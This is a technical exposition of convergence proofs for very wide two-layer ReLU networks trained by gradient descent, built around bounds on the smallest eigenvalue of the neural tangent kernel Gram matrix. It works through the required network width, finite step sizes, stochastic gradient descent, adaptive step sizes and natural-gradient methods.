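Panigrahi and colleagues took 10,000 random images from CIFAR-10, rescaled them and added two coordinates, so that all had length 1 and none were close to opposite. Every pair was at least 0.1 apart, so λ0 is at least about 0.0014 by the last formula. If the closest pair is exactly 0.1 apart, λ0 is at most 0.018. With λ0 in that range and δ = 0.1, the theorem would require between 10³⁴ and 3 × 10³⁸ neurons for these images, ignoring constant factors.

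The table compares the three lower bounds for n = 10,000, s = 0.1 and d = 3000, which is about the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image. It sets the unknown constants to 1, so only large differences between the bounds are meaningful. For example, Song's constant must be smaller than 1, because setting it to 1 gives a lower bound of 0.033, which is above the upper limit of 0.018.

| Lower bound | Order | Value with constant 1 |
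|---|---|---|
| Panigrahi and colleagues | s^1.5/(log n)^1.5 | 0.0011 |
| Karhadkar and colleagues | s²/(1 + d log(1/s)/log d)³ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Song | θ/√(log n) | 0.033 |

All these bounds concern the first-layer weights. If only the output weights a_r are trained, the matrix's (i, j) entry is the average of max(0, w·x_i) max(0, w·x_j), and its power series has much smaller high-order coefficients. Becchetti and colleagues prove a lower bound of order θ³/(log n)^1.5 on the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix, but they do not know whether it is the best possible. Training both layers adds the two matrices, so the smallest eigenvalue is at least as large as for the first layer alone.

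### Random inputs

For inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, the size of λ0 depends mainly on the dimension. There are about n²/2 pairs of inputs, and the probability that a given pair is within a distance s is roughly s^(d−1), so the closest pair is about n^(−2/(d−1)) apart. Karhadkar and colleagues use this to show that the smallest eigenvalue lies between n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)), up to logarithmic factors. Combining Song's bound with the same distance estimate raises the lower limit to n^(−2/(d−1)), again up to logarithmic factors.

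In three dimensions, λ0 is then of order 1/n, so the factor 1/λ0⁴ in the theorem grows like n⁴ and the required width grows like n¹⁰ instead of n⁶. As d increases, the exponent 2/(d−1) shrinks, and once d is of order log n, λ0 no longer falls as n grows.

In high dimensions, the power series gives a lower bound on λ0. Du and colleagues' experiments use 1000 random inputs in 1000 dimensions, where a typical inner product is about 0.03. Without the first and second powers, the coefficients sum to ¼ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091. The fourth powers of the inner products average about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so they add up to only 0.003 over a whole row. Gershgorin's theorem then gives λ0 ≥ 0.09 or so, so the value of 0.1 in the earlier numerical examples is realistic for data of this kind. With more inputs, the same argument works after leaving out more powers. If n grows like d^a, it is enough to keep only the powers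 above 2a, so λ0 stays above a constant that depends on a.

### Deep networks

*Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar, 2020) extends this argument to deep ReLU networks in which all layers are trained. The inputs are drawn from a distribution with "Lipschitz concentration", which means that any function that changes slowly with the input is nearly constant over most of the distribution. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on a sphere or a cube have this property.

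For inputs of length about √d, they show that the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting matrix is at least a constant times d and at most a constant times Ld. Dividing by d gives the bounds for inputs of length 1. The lower bound holds with high probability as long as n grows no faster than a power of d. The proof splits the matrix into one positive semidefinite term per layer and uses Schur's inequality to bound each term separately.

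They also show that, for finite widths and a fixed failure probability, a single hidden layer with on the order of n(log n)² neurons is enough to keep the smallest eigenvalue of the initial matrix away from zero. This layer can be anywhere in the network, and the other layers can be much narrower. The result covers only the start of training and does not show that the eigenvalue stays large while the weights move.

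For deep networks on arbitrary inputs, Karhadkar and colleagues prove a lower bound of roughly s⁴/d³. The factor is s⁴, rather than the s² in their bound for one hidden layer, because the proof uses the first hidden layer's outputs instead of its on/off pattern. Their upper bound is proportional to L and does not depend on the separation, so the two bounds are far apart when inputs are close together.

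### Other activation functions

The positivity proof and the power-series bound both depend on the jump in the slope of the ReLU. The jump keeps the high-order coefficients, which distinguish similar inputs, fairly large. For a smoother activation function these coefficients shrink faster, so λ0 can be much smaller for the same inputs.

Polynomial activations are the extreme case. If each neuron outputs (w·x)² instead of max(0, w·x), its derivative with respect to w is 2(w·x)x, and every entry of this derivative is a quadratic expression in x. At most d(d+1)/2 quadratic expressions in d variables can be linearly independent, so H has a zero eigenvalue whenever n exceeds d(d+1)/2, however wide the network is and however far apart the inputs are. For polynomials of degree p, Panigrahi and colleagues find zero eigenvalues when the inputs span at most about n^(1/p) dimensions.

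Tanh is smooth but not a polynomial, so its limiting kernel is positive definite on the sphere, by a result of Jacot and colleagues. But the smallest eigenvalue can be too small to be useful. Panigrahi and colleagues show that if the inputs span d′ dimensions, and d′ is at most of order (log n)^0.75, then with high probability this eigenvalue is at most exp(−c·n^(1/(2d′))) for some constant c > 0. They approximate the derivative of tanh by a polynomial and find a combination of examples on which the polynomial part cancels.

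The ELU, which equals z for positive z and e^z − 1 for negative z, is between the two. Its slope is continuous, but its second derivative jumps at zero. Panigrahi and colleagues prove a lower bound of order s³/(n⁸ log n) for functions of this type, which is far weaker than the bound for the ReLU but still only polynomially small. In their experiments with a million neurons and synthetic inputs taken from a circle, the ReLU and ELU networks had larger eigenvalues at the start than the tanh networks, and their training error fell faster.

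Low-dimensional data cause this trouble for tanh only in shallow networks. Each random tanh layer roughly preserves the lengths of its inputs and brings their inner products closer to zero. Panigrahi and colleagues show that after on the order of log(1/s) layers, the inputs to the last layer are far enough apart for the smallest eigenvalue to be at least exp(−C√(log n)), for some constant C. This bound shrinks more slowly than any power of 1/n.

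## The proof, step by step

The proof follows the network's predictions, u(t), instead of its weights. The lecture notes *Global convergence of Gradient Descent* (Du and Rangarajan, 2022) explain why. A classical convergence proof shows that the weights approach the minimum of the loss, which works if there is only one minimum. A very wide network has infinitely many weight settings that fit the training data, and nobody knows in advance which one gradient descent will approach. The predictions, however, have a single target, the label vector y.

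The proof for gradient flow combines two bounds. If no neuron has moved far, the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) is still large. If that eigenvalue has stayed large so far, no neuron has moved far. Each bound assumes what the other proves, so the proof also needs an argument to avoid circularity, and that argument determines how wide the network must be.

### The equation for the predictions

The equation du/dt = H(t)(y − u) follows from the chain rule. Under gradient flow, example j contributes a_r x_j (y_j − u_j)/√m to the velocity of w_r if neuron r is on for x_j. If the neuron is also on for x_i, this contribution changes u_i at the rate (1/m)(x_i·x_j)(y_j − u_j), because a_r² = 1. Summing over all neurons and examples gives the equation exactly.

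The inputs are fixed, so H(t) depends on the weights only through the activation pattern, meaning which neurons are on for which inputs. A weight vector can grow, shrink or turn without affecting H, as long as no inner product w_r·x_i changes sign. Counting the sign changes is therefore enough to bound the change in H.

The ReLU has no derivative at zero, so the velocity is not well defined when w_r·x_i is exactly zero. Du and colleagues note that gradient flow is strictly a differential inclusion, meaning that a set of velocities is permitted at such points and the neuron may count as on, off or anything in between. *Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression in Interpolation Space* (2026) shows for a related network why the equation for the predictions still holds. A weight vector may move along the boundary where w_r·x_i = 0 for some time. But w_r·x_i then has derivative zero at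 almost all of those times, so the neuron's output on x_i does not change, whatever slope the ReLU is assigned there. The chain rule therefore holds at almost every moment, and the matrix in it is still positive semidefinite.

### How far the neurons may move

At the widths in the theorem, the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) is at least ¾λ0 with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof still works if training lowers this bound by another λ0/4, to λ0/2.

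Suppose no weight vector is further than R from its starting point. Because x_i has length 1, the inner product w_r·x_i has changed by at most R. So neuron r can have switched on or off for x_i only if |w_r(0)·x_i| was at most R. The starting value w_r(0)·x_i is a standard Gaussian, whose density is at most 1/√(2π), about 0.4, so it lies between −R and R with probability at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R.

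Let q_i be the share of neurons that start this close to the boundary for x_i. A neuron can change the entry H_ij only by switching for x_i or for x_j, and |x_i·x_j| is at most 1, so

|H_ij(t) − H_ij(0)| ≤ q_i + q_j.

Over all n² entries, the changes add up to at most 2n(q_1 + … + q_n). The expected value of this sum is at most 4n²R/√(2π). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

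Σ_ij |H_ij(t) − H_ij(0)| ≤ 4n²R/(√(2π)δ).

What remains is to get from the entries to the smallest eigenvalue, which is the minimum of vᵀHv over all v of length 1. For any such v, the change in vᵀHv is the sum of v_i v_j (H_ij(t) − H_ij(0)) over all i and j. No product v_i v_j is larger than 1 in absolute value, so vᵀHv changes by no more than the sum above. That sum is at most λ0/4 if

R = √(2π)δλ0/(16n²) ≈ 0.16 δλ0/n²,

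and then the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) is at least ¾λ0 − ¼λ0 = λ0/2.

The shares q_i depend only on the starting weights. This matters because later weights depend on every neuron's starting point and on all the labels, and nobody has a usable formula for their distribution. The bound doesn't need one because it covers every possible movement within R at once, even one chosen to switch as many neurons as possible. The first version of the paper states the bound for a given time t. The published version states it for any set of weights within R of the start, as the rest of the proof requires.

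For n = 1000 and λ0 = δ = 0.1, R is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. This is extremely small compared with the length of a starting weight vector, which is about 32 in 1000 dimensions. However, R does not depend on the width, while the distance the neurons travel does.

### How far the neurons do move

Now suppose that the smallest eigenvalue of H(s) has been at least λ0/2 at all times s up to t. The earlier bound for gradient flow, with λ_min = λ0/2, then gives

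‖y − u(s)‖² ≤ e^(−λ0 s)‖y − u(0)‖².

This is the error bound in the theorem. It also limits how far the neurons travel. Each term in the velocity of neuron r has length at most |y_i − u_i|/√m, so by the triangle inequality the speed is at most (1/√m) Σ_i |y_i − u_i|. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this sum by √n ‖y − u‖. Taking the square root of the error bound then gives

‖dw_r/ds‖ ≤ √(n/m) e^(−λ0 s/2) ‖y − u(0)‖.

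The integral of e^(−λ0 s/2) over all s ≥ 0 is 2/λ0, so no neuron ever gets further from its starting point than

R′ = 2√n ‖y − u(0)‖/(√m λ0).

Because the error decays exponentially, the neurons slow down as training proceeds, and the total distance they move is finite even for an unlimited run. This is why the width in the theorem does not depend on the target accuracy, unlike the width in Li and Liang's theorem. In their lecture notes, Du and Rangarajan simplify by treating the errors as constant up to time t, which gives a bound of Ct/√m on the distance, for some constant C. That bound is enough for any fixed training time, but it grows with t, so a longer run would need a wider network.

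The published version of the paper mistakenly bounds the speed here with e^(−λ0 s) instead of its square root, e^(−λ0 s/2), which makes the resulting bound half as large as R′. The first version has the correct exponent and the factor of 2. Song and Yang (2019) repeat the mistake in their version of the proof, in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*. Neither theorem is affected, because correcting the bound multiplies the required width by four, and both theorems leave such constants unspecified.

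### Why such small movements can fit the labels

The network can fit arbitrary labels even though each neuron moves only a distance of order 1/√m, because the resulting changes in the output add up. At the start, the neurons' contributions to the output have random signs a_r and mostly cancel. During training, neuron r moves by an amount proportional to a_r, and the network then multiplies the neuron's output by a_r again. Because a_r² = 1, the signs drop out, and the neurons' contributions to the same correction add up. Each contribution is only of order 1/m, but m of them together change the output by an amount of order 1.

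With a single training example, one can calculate everything. Take an input x of length 1 with label y = 1, and suppose that the initial prediction happens to be 0. About half the neurons are on, so H is about ½ and the error shrinks like e^(−t/2). Every active neuron moves along x or against it, depending on its sign, by a total of

(1/√m) ∫ e^(−t/2) dt = 2/√m.

Each of the m/2 active neurons raises the output by (1/√m) × (2/√m) = 2/m, so together they raise it by 1, the amount needed to match the label. Each active neuron moves by 2/√m, which is 0.02 in a network with 10,000 neurons and 0.002 in one with a million.

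The active neurons with a_r = +1 move away from the boundary w_r·x = 0, and those with a_r = −1 move towards it. With 10,000 neurons, about 0.8% of all neurons start with w_r·x between 0 and 0.02, and half of these have a_r = −1. So about 40 neurons switch off, and H falls from 0.5 to 0.496. With a million neurons, about 400 switch off, but this is a tenth of the previous share, so H falls only to 0.4996. More neurons switch in a wider network, but its Gram matrix changes less.

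The combined movement of all the neurons does not shrink with the width. In the example it is the square root of (m/2) × (2/√m)², which is √2 for every m. Arora and colleagues prove a general version for networks that start with small weights, so that the initial predictions are close to zero. If the network is wide enough, the combined movement is at most about

√(yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y).

The formula comes from the linear model u = Jθ. Every gradient step adds a combination of the rows of J to the weights, so the total change has the form Jᵀc for some list c of n numbers. The final predictions equal y, so JJᵀc = y and c = H⁻¹y. The squared length of the change is cᵀJJᵀc = yᵀH⁻¹y. For the single example, with y = 1 and H = ½, this is 2, as before.

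### Breaking the circle

The two bounds could still fail together. The neurons might move so far that the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) becomes too small to keep the error shrinking, and the neurons would then keep moving.

Du and colleagues rule this out when R′ is smaller than R. Suppose a neuron does reach distance R from its starting point, and let t0 be the first time this happens. The weights move continuously and start at distance zero, so every neuron is within R up to t0. The smallest eigenvalue of H is therefore at least λ0/2 from time 0 to t0, so the movement bound applies over that period and places every neuron within R′ of its starting point. Since R′ is smaller than R, no neuron can be at distance R at time t0, which contradicts the choice of t0.

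So no neuron ever reaches distance R. Therefore, for all t ≥ 0, the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) is at least λ0/2 and the error decays exponentially. This is called a continuity or bootstrap argument. It needs the strict inequality R′ < R, because if R′ = R, a neuron could reach distance R without contradiction.

The argument uses the first time that a neuron moves too far, rather than the first time that the eigenvalue falls below λ0/2, because H(t) is not continuous. It jumps whenever a neuron switches, so its smallest eigenvalue could go from above λ0/2 to below it without ever equaling λ0/2. The weights move continuously under gradient flow, but they jump when gradient descent takes discrete steps, so the proof for that case uses induction over the steps instead.

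The argument also relies on the assumption that the flow exists at all times. This can fail only if the weights diverge in finite time. H(t) is positive semidefinite even when its smallest eigenvalue is tiny, so the error never grows. Each neuron's speed is therefore at most √(n/m)‖y − u(0)‖, which keeps the weights bounded over any finite time.

The published proof defines t0 by comparing the squared distance with R, but it should use the distance itself. Song and Yang give a fuller version of the argument, with the same error.

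*On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Adam for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) follows the same plan for a different algorithm and for networks trained to satisfy a differential equation. Its proof begins by showing that the smallest eigenvalue of the initial Gram matrix is at least ¾λ0. It then shows that the matrix is stable near the starting weights.

### Solving for the width

The whole proof now rests on the condition that R′ is smaller than R:

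2√n ‖y − u(0)‖/(√m λ0) < √(2π)δλ0/(16n²).

Solving for m gives

m > 163 n⁵‖y − u(0)‖²/(λ0⁴δ²).

If no label exceeds 1 in absolute value, the expected value of ‖y − u(0)‖² is at most 1.5n, so by Markov's inequality it stays below 1.5n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Inserting this gives

m > 245 n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³).

The proof allows a failure probability of δ in each of three places: the initial matrix, the number of neurons near a boundary, and the initial error. Reducing each to δ/3 brings the total down to δ but multiplies the required width by 27, so the constant in the bound on m becomes about 6600. For n = 1000 and λ0 = δ = 0.1, the bound requires 6.6 × 10²⁸ neurons. For the two inputs with inner product 0.8 and the same δ, it requires about 380 billion. The initial matrix also imposes a condition on m, but a much weaker one.

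R′ is proportional to 1/√m, so the required width m depends on the square of every other factor in the ratio of R′ to R. The table shows where each exponent comes from.

| Part of the proof | Factor in R′/R | Factor in the width |
|---|---|---|
| Distance R that keeps H stable | n²/(λ0δ) | n⁴/(λ0²δ²) |
| Speed of a neuron, relative to the error | √n | n |
| Time for the error to decay | 1/λ0 | 1/λ0² |
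| Initial error | √(n/δ) | n/δ |
| All together | n³/(λ0²δ^1.5) | n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³) |

A small λ0 therefore leaves less room for H to change and also slows training, which gives the neurons more time to move. The table also shows where the factor 1/κ² comes from when the starting weights have standard deviation κ. With smaller weights, more neurons start near a boundary, because the density of w_r(0)·x_i at zero is proportional to 1/κ, so R has to shrink in proportion to κ.

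### Where the proof is wasteful

Most of the powers of n in the required width come from the step from the entries of H to its smallest eigenvalue. For a unit vector v, that step bounds every product v_i v_j by 1, although the products are all only 1/n in size when v is spread evenly over the examples. If no entry of H changes by more than ε, then vᵀHv changes by at most ε(|v_1| + … + |v_n|)², which is at most nε, whereas the absolute changes summed over all entries can reach n²ε. Du and colleagues lose this factor of n when they bound the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, by the sum of the entries' absolute values. As Song and Yang point out, the two are equal only if the matrix has at most one nonzero entry. The lost factor is squared in the required width, so it contributes n².

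All three powers of 1/δ come from Markov's inequality. It uses only the mean of a random quantity, so it allows for the number of neurons near a boundary sometimes being far above average. That number counts how many of m independent events occur, and for large m such a count is almost never far from its mean. Song and Yang therefore use Bernstein's inequality, which takes the independence into account. They find that a given entry changes by more than 3R with probability at most e^(−mR/10), which is negligible at these widths.

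If all entries change by at most 3R, the smallest eigenvalue falls by at most 3nR, so R can be as large as λ0/(12n). For n = 1000 and λ0 = 0.1, this is 8.3 × 10⁻⁶. The neurons may then move about 5300 times as far as in the original proof with δ = 0.1. Song and Yang also replace Markov's inequality in the bound on the initial error, where n/δ becomes n times some logarithms. With the rest of the argument unchanged, they obtain a width of order

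(n⁴/λ0⁴) log³(n/δ).

In the running example this is about 8 × 10¹⁸ neurons, compared with 10²⁵ from the original formula, in both cases before constants.

The triangle inequality in the bound on a neuron's speed is exact only if all the examples pull the neuron in the same direction. In general, the length of Σ_i (y_i − u_i)x_i is at most ‖y − u‖ times the largest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the inputs. This singular value is √n if all inputs are parallel and 1 if they are perpendicular to each other. For 1000 random inputs in 1000 dimensions, it is about 2, while √n is about 32, so the original estimate makes the required width about 250 times too large for such data. If the inputs all point in roughly the same direction, the singular value is close to √n and the sharper bound barely reduces the required width.

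The movement bound is also loose because it treats the whole error as if it shrank at the slowest rate the proof allows, although the parts that belong to larger eigenvalues disappear much sooner. The formula for the combined movement accounts for this: a part of y that belongs to the eigenvalue λ adds its squared size divided by λ to the square of the movement. Even if all of y belonged to the smallest eigenvalue, the combined movement would be only ‖y‖/√λ0, and the root-mean-square movement per neuron would be ‖y‖/√(mλ0). For n = 1000, labels of ±1 and λ0 = 0.1, this is 100/√m. With a typical initial error, R′ is about 24,500/√m, so the proof allows each neuron to move about 245 times as far as this.

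## Finite step sizes, both layers and other training algorithms

The gradient-flow proof relies on infinitely small steps. In a finite step, each weight vector moves a finite distance, and a neuron can switch on or off partway through. Suppose w_r·x_i is 0.01 and a step lowers it by 0.03. The gradient formula treats the neuron as on for the whole step, so it predicts that the neuron's output will fall by 0.03, but the output actually falls by 0.01. The predictions therefore no longer follow u(k+1) − y = (I − ηH(k))(u(k) − y) exactly, and the proof has to bound the difference.

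### Neurons that might switch

For each input x_i, Du and colleagues set aside the neurons that start within R of the boundary between on and off, meaning that |w_r(0)·x_i| < R. As long as no weight vector moves further than R, every other neuron either stays on or stays off for x_i, and its output changes linearly during a step. For n = 1000 and λ0 = δ = 0.1, only about one neuron in 800 million is set aside for a given input.

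The linear formula may be wrong for these few neurons, but not by much, because the output of a ReLU never changes by more than its input does. Write

u(k+1) − y = (I − ηH(k))(u(k) − y) + e(k),

where e(k) collects everything that the set-aside neurons can spoil. By Markov's inequality, their number, added up over all n inputs, is at most 0.8mnR/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. This gives

‖e(k)‖ ≤ 0.8η(n² + n^1.5)(R/δ)‖u(k) − y‖.

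The n² comes from removing the set-aside neurons from H(k), and the n^1.5 from their actual changes in output. Du and colleagues then expand the square of the new error and obtain

‖u(k+1) − y‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ0 + 1.6η(n² + n^1.5)R/δ + η²n²)‖u(k) − y‖².

The term −ηλ0 is the progress that gradient flow would make in time η. The next term is the disturbance from neurons that might switch. The last term bounds the squared length of the change in the prediction vector, because each of the n predictions changes by at most η√n‖u(k) − y‖ in one step.

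The theorem promises a factor of 1 − ηλ0/2, so the two disturbances together may use up ηλ0/2. If each gets half, R must be about 0.16δλ0/n², almost exactly the value for gradient flow, and η²n² ≤ ηλ0/4 requires

η ≤ λ0/(4n²).

This is where the theorem's small step size comes from. (The published proof omits the δ from R at this point, but it needs the δ.)

The rest is induction. If the error bound holds up to step k, then adding up the lengths of the steps shows that no neuron has moved further than

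4√n‖y − u(0)‖/(√m λ0)

by step k + 1. The step size cancels, because smaller steps shrink the error more slowly and so there are more of them. If this distance is less than R, the recursion applies to the next step, and the bound holds at k + 1 too. The distance is twice the one for gradient flow, so the required width is about four times as large, and still of order n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³).

### Larger steps

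With a fixed matrix H, gradient descent converges for every step size η below 2/‖H‖, where ‖H‖ is the largest eigenvalue of H. The eigenvalues of H∞ average ½, so its largest eigenvalue is at most n/2 and often far smaller. A limit of λ0/n² on η is therefore much stricter than necessary.

The proof requires small steps because of the term η²n². It combines the largest possible change in the predictions, which happens along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, with the slowest possible progress, which happens along eigenvectors with small ones. These two worst cases don't occur along the same eigenvector. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, one step multiplies the squared error by 1 − 2ηλ + η²λ², and the last term cancels at most half of the progress as long as ηλ ≤ 1. *Global Convergence of Adaptive Gradient Methods for An Over-parameterized Neural Network* (Wu, Du and Ward, 2019) uses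 this to allow steps of order 1/‖H∞‖, which reduces the number of steps from order (n²/λ0²) log(1/ε) to order (‖H∞‖/λ0) log(1/ε).

They also measured the eigenvalues of H(k) for 1000 Gaussian inputs in 200 dimensions and a network with 5000 neurons. Over the first 100 steps, the largest was around 2.8 and the smallest around 0.19. For strongly correlated inputs, the largest and smallest were about 291 and 0.033. Ignoring constant factors, the permitted step size for the uncorrelated data rises from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 0.4.

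Their theorem keeps the width at n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³), but part of the proof uses a smaller R, of order λ0δ/n³, which would require n⁸/(λ0⁴δ³). The later version of the paper states the larger figure. In fact n⁶ is enough, as one can see by working with the error instead of its square. If η ≤ 1/‖H(k)‖, multiplying by I − ηH(k) shrinks the error by a factor of at most 1 − ηλ0/2. With the original R, e(k) adds back no more than ηλ0/8 times the error, so

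‖u(k+1) − y‖ ≤ (1 − 3ηλ0/8)‖u(k) − y‖.

The fixed-matrix model diverges when the step size exceeds 2/‖H‖. If training still succeeds with such a step size, it succeeds because H changes, so a proof that keeps H nearly constant cannot cover this case.

Momentum, which adds β times the previous step to each new one, is another way to speed up training. With a fixed matrix, the errors follow

u(k+1) − y = (I − ηH)(u(k) − y) + β(u(k) − u(k−1)),

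and the best choice of η and β brings the number of steps down to order √(‖H‖/λ_min) log(1/ε). But the squared error can rise along the way, so an induction that needs it to fall at every step breaks down. Du and colleagues suggested measuring progress by some other quantity for methods of this kind.

### Training both layers

If training also changes the output weights a_r, each prediction has m more derivatives, max(0, w_r·x_i)/√m. Under gradient flow the predictions then obey

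du/dt = (H(t) + G(t))(y − u), with G_ij = (1/m) Σ_r max(0, w_r·x_i) max(0, w_r·x_j).

G is the Gram matrix of the new derivatives, so it is positive semidefinite. It can speed up the decay of the error but not slow it down, so the bound e^(−λ0 t) still holds.

Training both layers can speed up fitting considerably. For two inputs with inner product 0.8, the smallest eigenvalue of H∞ is 0.182 and the smallest eigenvalue of the corresponding limit of G is 0.086. Both have the eigenvector (1, −1), so the smallest eigenvalue of the sum is 0.268. In a very wide network, training both layers therefore separates these two predictions almost one and a half times as fast as training the first layer alone.

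The new difficulty is that a_r² appears in H and no longer stays at 1. Du and colleagues split the permitted change in H, λ0/4, equally between neurons that switch and output weights that drift. The second half requires every a_r to stay within λ0/(16n²) of its starting value. The speed of a_r is proportional to the output of its neuron, and among m neurons and n inputs some starting outputs are unusually large. With high probability none exceeds 3√log(mn/δ), which puts a logarithm into the width:

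m of order n⁶ log(m/δ)/(λ0⁴δ³).

Even this bound is larger than necessary. The condition on a_r requires only n⁶ log(mn/δ)/(λ0⁴δ), because its permitted distance contains no δ. The condition on w_r has no logarithm, so the logarithm makes no difference when δ is small.

The theorem for both layers covers only gradient flow. With finite steps, a_r and w_r change at the same time and the output contains their product, so each step adds an error proportional to η². The factor 1/√m keeps this error small, because each of the m neurons contributes a term of order 1/m^1.5, for a total of order 1/√m.

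### One example at a time

In its simplest form, stochastic gradient descent picks one example j at random for each step and takes a gradient step on that example's loss alone. If the matrix H is fixed, the step changes prediction i by −ηH_ij(u_j − y_j), so correcting one prediction also changes the others.

For the same two inputs, H∞ has ½ on the diagonal and 0.318 off it. With a step size of 1 and errors of 0.5 and −1, a step on the first example changes the errors to 0.25 and −1.16, which raises the squared error from 1.25 to 1.41. A step on the second example instead changes them to 0.82 and −0.5, which lowers the squared error to 0.92. The average of the two outcomes is 1.16, so a step on an example picked at random lowers the squared error on average, although it raises it half the time.

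For n examples, averaging over the choice of j gives

average of ‖u(k+1) − y‖² ≤ (1 − 2ηλ_min/n + η²M/n)‖u(k) − y‖²,

where M is the largest squared length of any column of H, at most about ‖H‖/2. The two η terms balance when η is of order λ_min/‖H‖, and the number of steps is then of order (n‖H‖/λ_min²) log(1/ε). The noise does not stop the error from reaching zero, because the gradient of each example is proportional to its own error. When the network fits every example, all n gradients vanish together. The step size can therefore stay constant, whereas it normally has to shrink in stochastic methods.

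Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, prove a bound of this form for a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. They train only the first layer, and for typical data the theorem needs about n² weights in total. They mention an analogous result for the ReLU but do not write it out.

A stochastic run can leave the neighbourhood where H is stable, so the theorem includes a probability for this in addition to the one for the starting weights. For networks with many weights, the probability of leaving is at most about 4/ν, where the user chooses ν, and the permitted step size is proportional to 1/ν. Limiting this probability to about 10% therefore requires ν = 40, and reducing the limit to 1% makes training ten times as slow. The error bound is an average over the runs that stay in the neighbourhood.

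For typical inputs with n ≥ d, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi find that about (n²/d) log(1/ε) stochastic gradient steps are enough. That is (n/d) log(1/ε) passes through the data, the same as their bound for the full gradient. The two bounds match because the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, is roughly constant for such inputs. When λ_min is small, the stochastic bound is worse by another factor of 1/λ_min.

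### Step sizes that adjust themselves

A step size of order 1/‖H∞‖ is only useful to someone who knows ‖H∞‖, and computing it for a large dataset is expensive. Wu, Du and Ward propose an algorithm, AdaLoss, that finds a suitable step size during training. It divides the step size η by a number b that grows with the error:

b(k+1)² = b(k)² + α²√n‖y − u(k)‖.

It resembles AdaGrad, a standard method that divides by the square root of a running total of squared gradients. The recursion for the error is the one for gradient descent with η/b in place of η, so up to constants

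‖u(k+1) − y‖² ≤ (1 − (ηλ0/b)(1 − η‖H∞‖/b))‖u(k) − y‖².

If b starts above about η‖H∞‖, the steps are small enough from the beginning. The error then shrinks geometrically, so the amounts added to b have a finite sum and the step size never falls to zero. The number of steps is of order

(b(0)/(ηλ0) + α²n/(η²λ0²√δ)) log(1/ε).

If b starts too small, the error may grow at first, but a large error also makes b grow quickly. As long as the squared error is above ε, every step adds at least α²√(nε) to b², so after roughly η²‖H∞‖²/(α²√(nε)) steps either the squared error has fallen to ε or b is large enough. This number of steps grows like 1/√ε instead of log(1/ε), so the guarantee is much weaker than linear convergence when b starts too small.

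The neurons also move during this phase, which adds a term of order (η/α)⁴n⁴‖H∞‖⁴/(λ0⁴δ²) to the required width. The rule adds the error rather than its square so that this term does not depend on ε. With the square, which is closer to AdaGrad, the only bound obtained on the early movement grows with the number of steps.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2021) still switched to the square in *AdaLoss*. The width they require is n⁸/(λ0⁴δ³) for a good starting value, but for a bad one it includes a term that grows like 1/ε. The revised theorem therefore loses the independence from ε that distinguished Du and colleagues' result from Li and Liang's, at least when the initial steps are too large. Wu, Xie and colleagues also combined their rule with Adam, the most common adaptive optimiser, but tested this version only in experiments. The 2026 paper on physics-informed networks, mentioned in the account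 of the gradient-flow proof, extends the Gram matrix argument to a form of Adam.

### Natural gradient and Gauss–Newton

All these methods slow down when λ0 is small. Natural gradient descent avoids this by rescaling the gradient with the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change in the weights affects the network's predictions. With the squared loss and more weights than examples, the step is

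θ(k+1) = θ(k) − ηJᵀH⁻¹(u(k) − y).

Multiplying by J gives the change in the predictions, −ηHH⁻¹(u − y) = −η(u − y). H cancels, so every component of the error is multiplied by the same factor, 1 − η. With a fixed Jacobian and η = 1, one step fits every label.

In a real network J changes during the step. Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, assume that J stays within (γ/3)√λ_min(H(0)) of its starting value, for some γ below ½, in the region that training can reach. The recursion is then

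‖u(k+1) − y‖² ≤ (1 − 2η + 2ηγ + η²(1 + γ)²)‖u(k) − y‖²,

which is at most (1 − η)‖u(k) − y‖² if η ≤ (1 − 2γ)/(1 + γ)². Neither n nor λ0 appears in the rate. With η = ½, twenty steps reduce the squared error by a factor of a million for any dataset that meets the conditions.

The dependence on λ0 moves into the width. For two-layer ReLU networks, Zhang, Martens and Grosse need m to be of order

n⁴/(κ²λ0⁴δ³),

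where κ is the standard deviation of the starting weights. If λ0 is small, the weights have to travel further to separate similar inputs, and J has less room to change before H becomes singular. The power of n is 4 instead of 6 because the proof limits the combined movement of all neurons. A neuron has to travel at least as far as its boundary in order to switch, so a limited total movement can switch only a limited number of neurons. Reaching the one-step limit takes enormous widths, however: γ shrinks only like m^(−1/6), so making it ten times smaller requires a million times as many neurons.

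Each step also costs more, since it involves solving a system of n equations. For 50,000 training images, H has 2.5 billion entries. K-FAC, an approximation that practitioners use on large networks, replaces the Fisher matrix with a product of two smaller matrices. In a wide two-layer network, Zhang, Martens and Grosse find that the error on example i then shrinks by a factor of about

1 − η x_iᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_i

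per step, where X is the matrix whose rows are the inputs. The rate depends on how evenly the inputs cover the d dimensions, and near-duplicates do not slow it down. The near-duplicates still matter for the width, which depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix without the factors x_i·x_j. That eigenvalue is never larger than λ0.

Cai, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Gram-Gauss-Newton Method*, derive the same update by solving, at each step, the kernel regression problem defined by the current Gram matrix. They show that this is the Gauss–Newton method with the smallest possible change in the weights. For sufficiently wide networks they prove quadratic convergence, meaning that the new error is at most a constant times the square of the old one. The reason is simplest for a smooth activation function and η = 1, where the only error left after a step comes from the change in J during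 the step. The size of this error is governed by the change in J times the length of the step. Both are proportional to the old error, so their product is proportional to its square.

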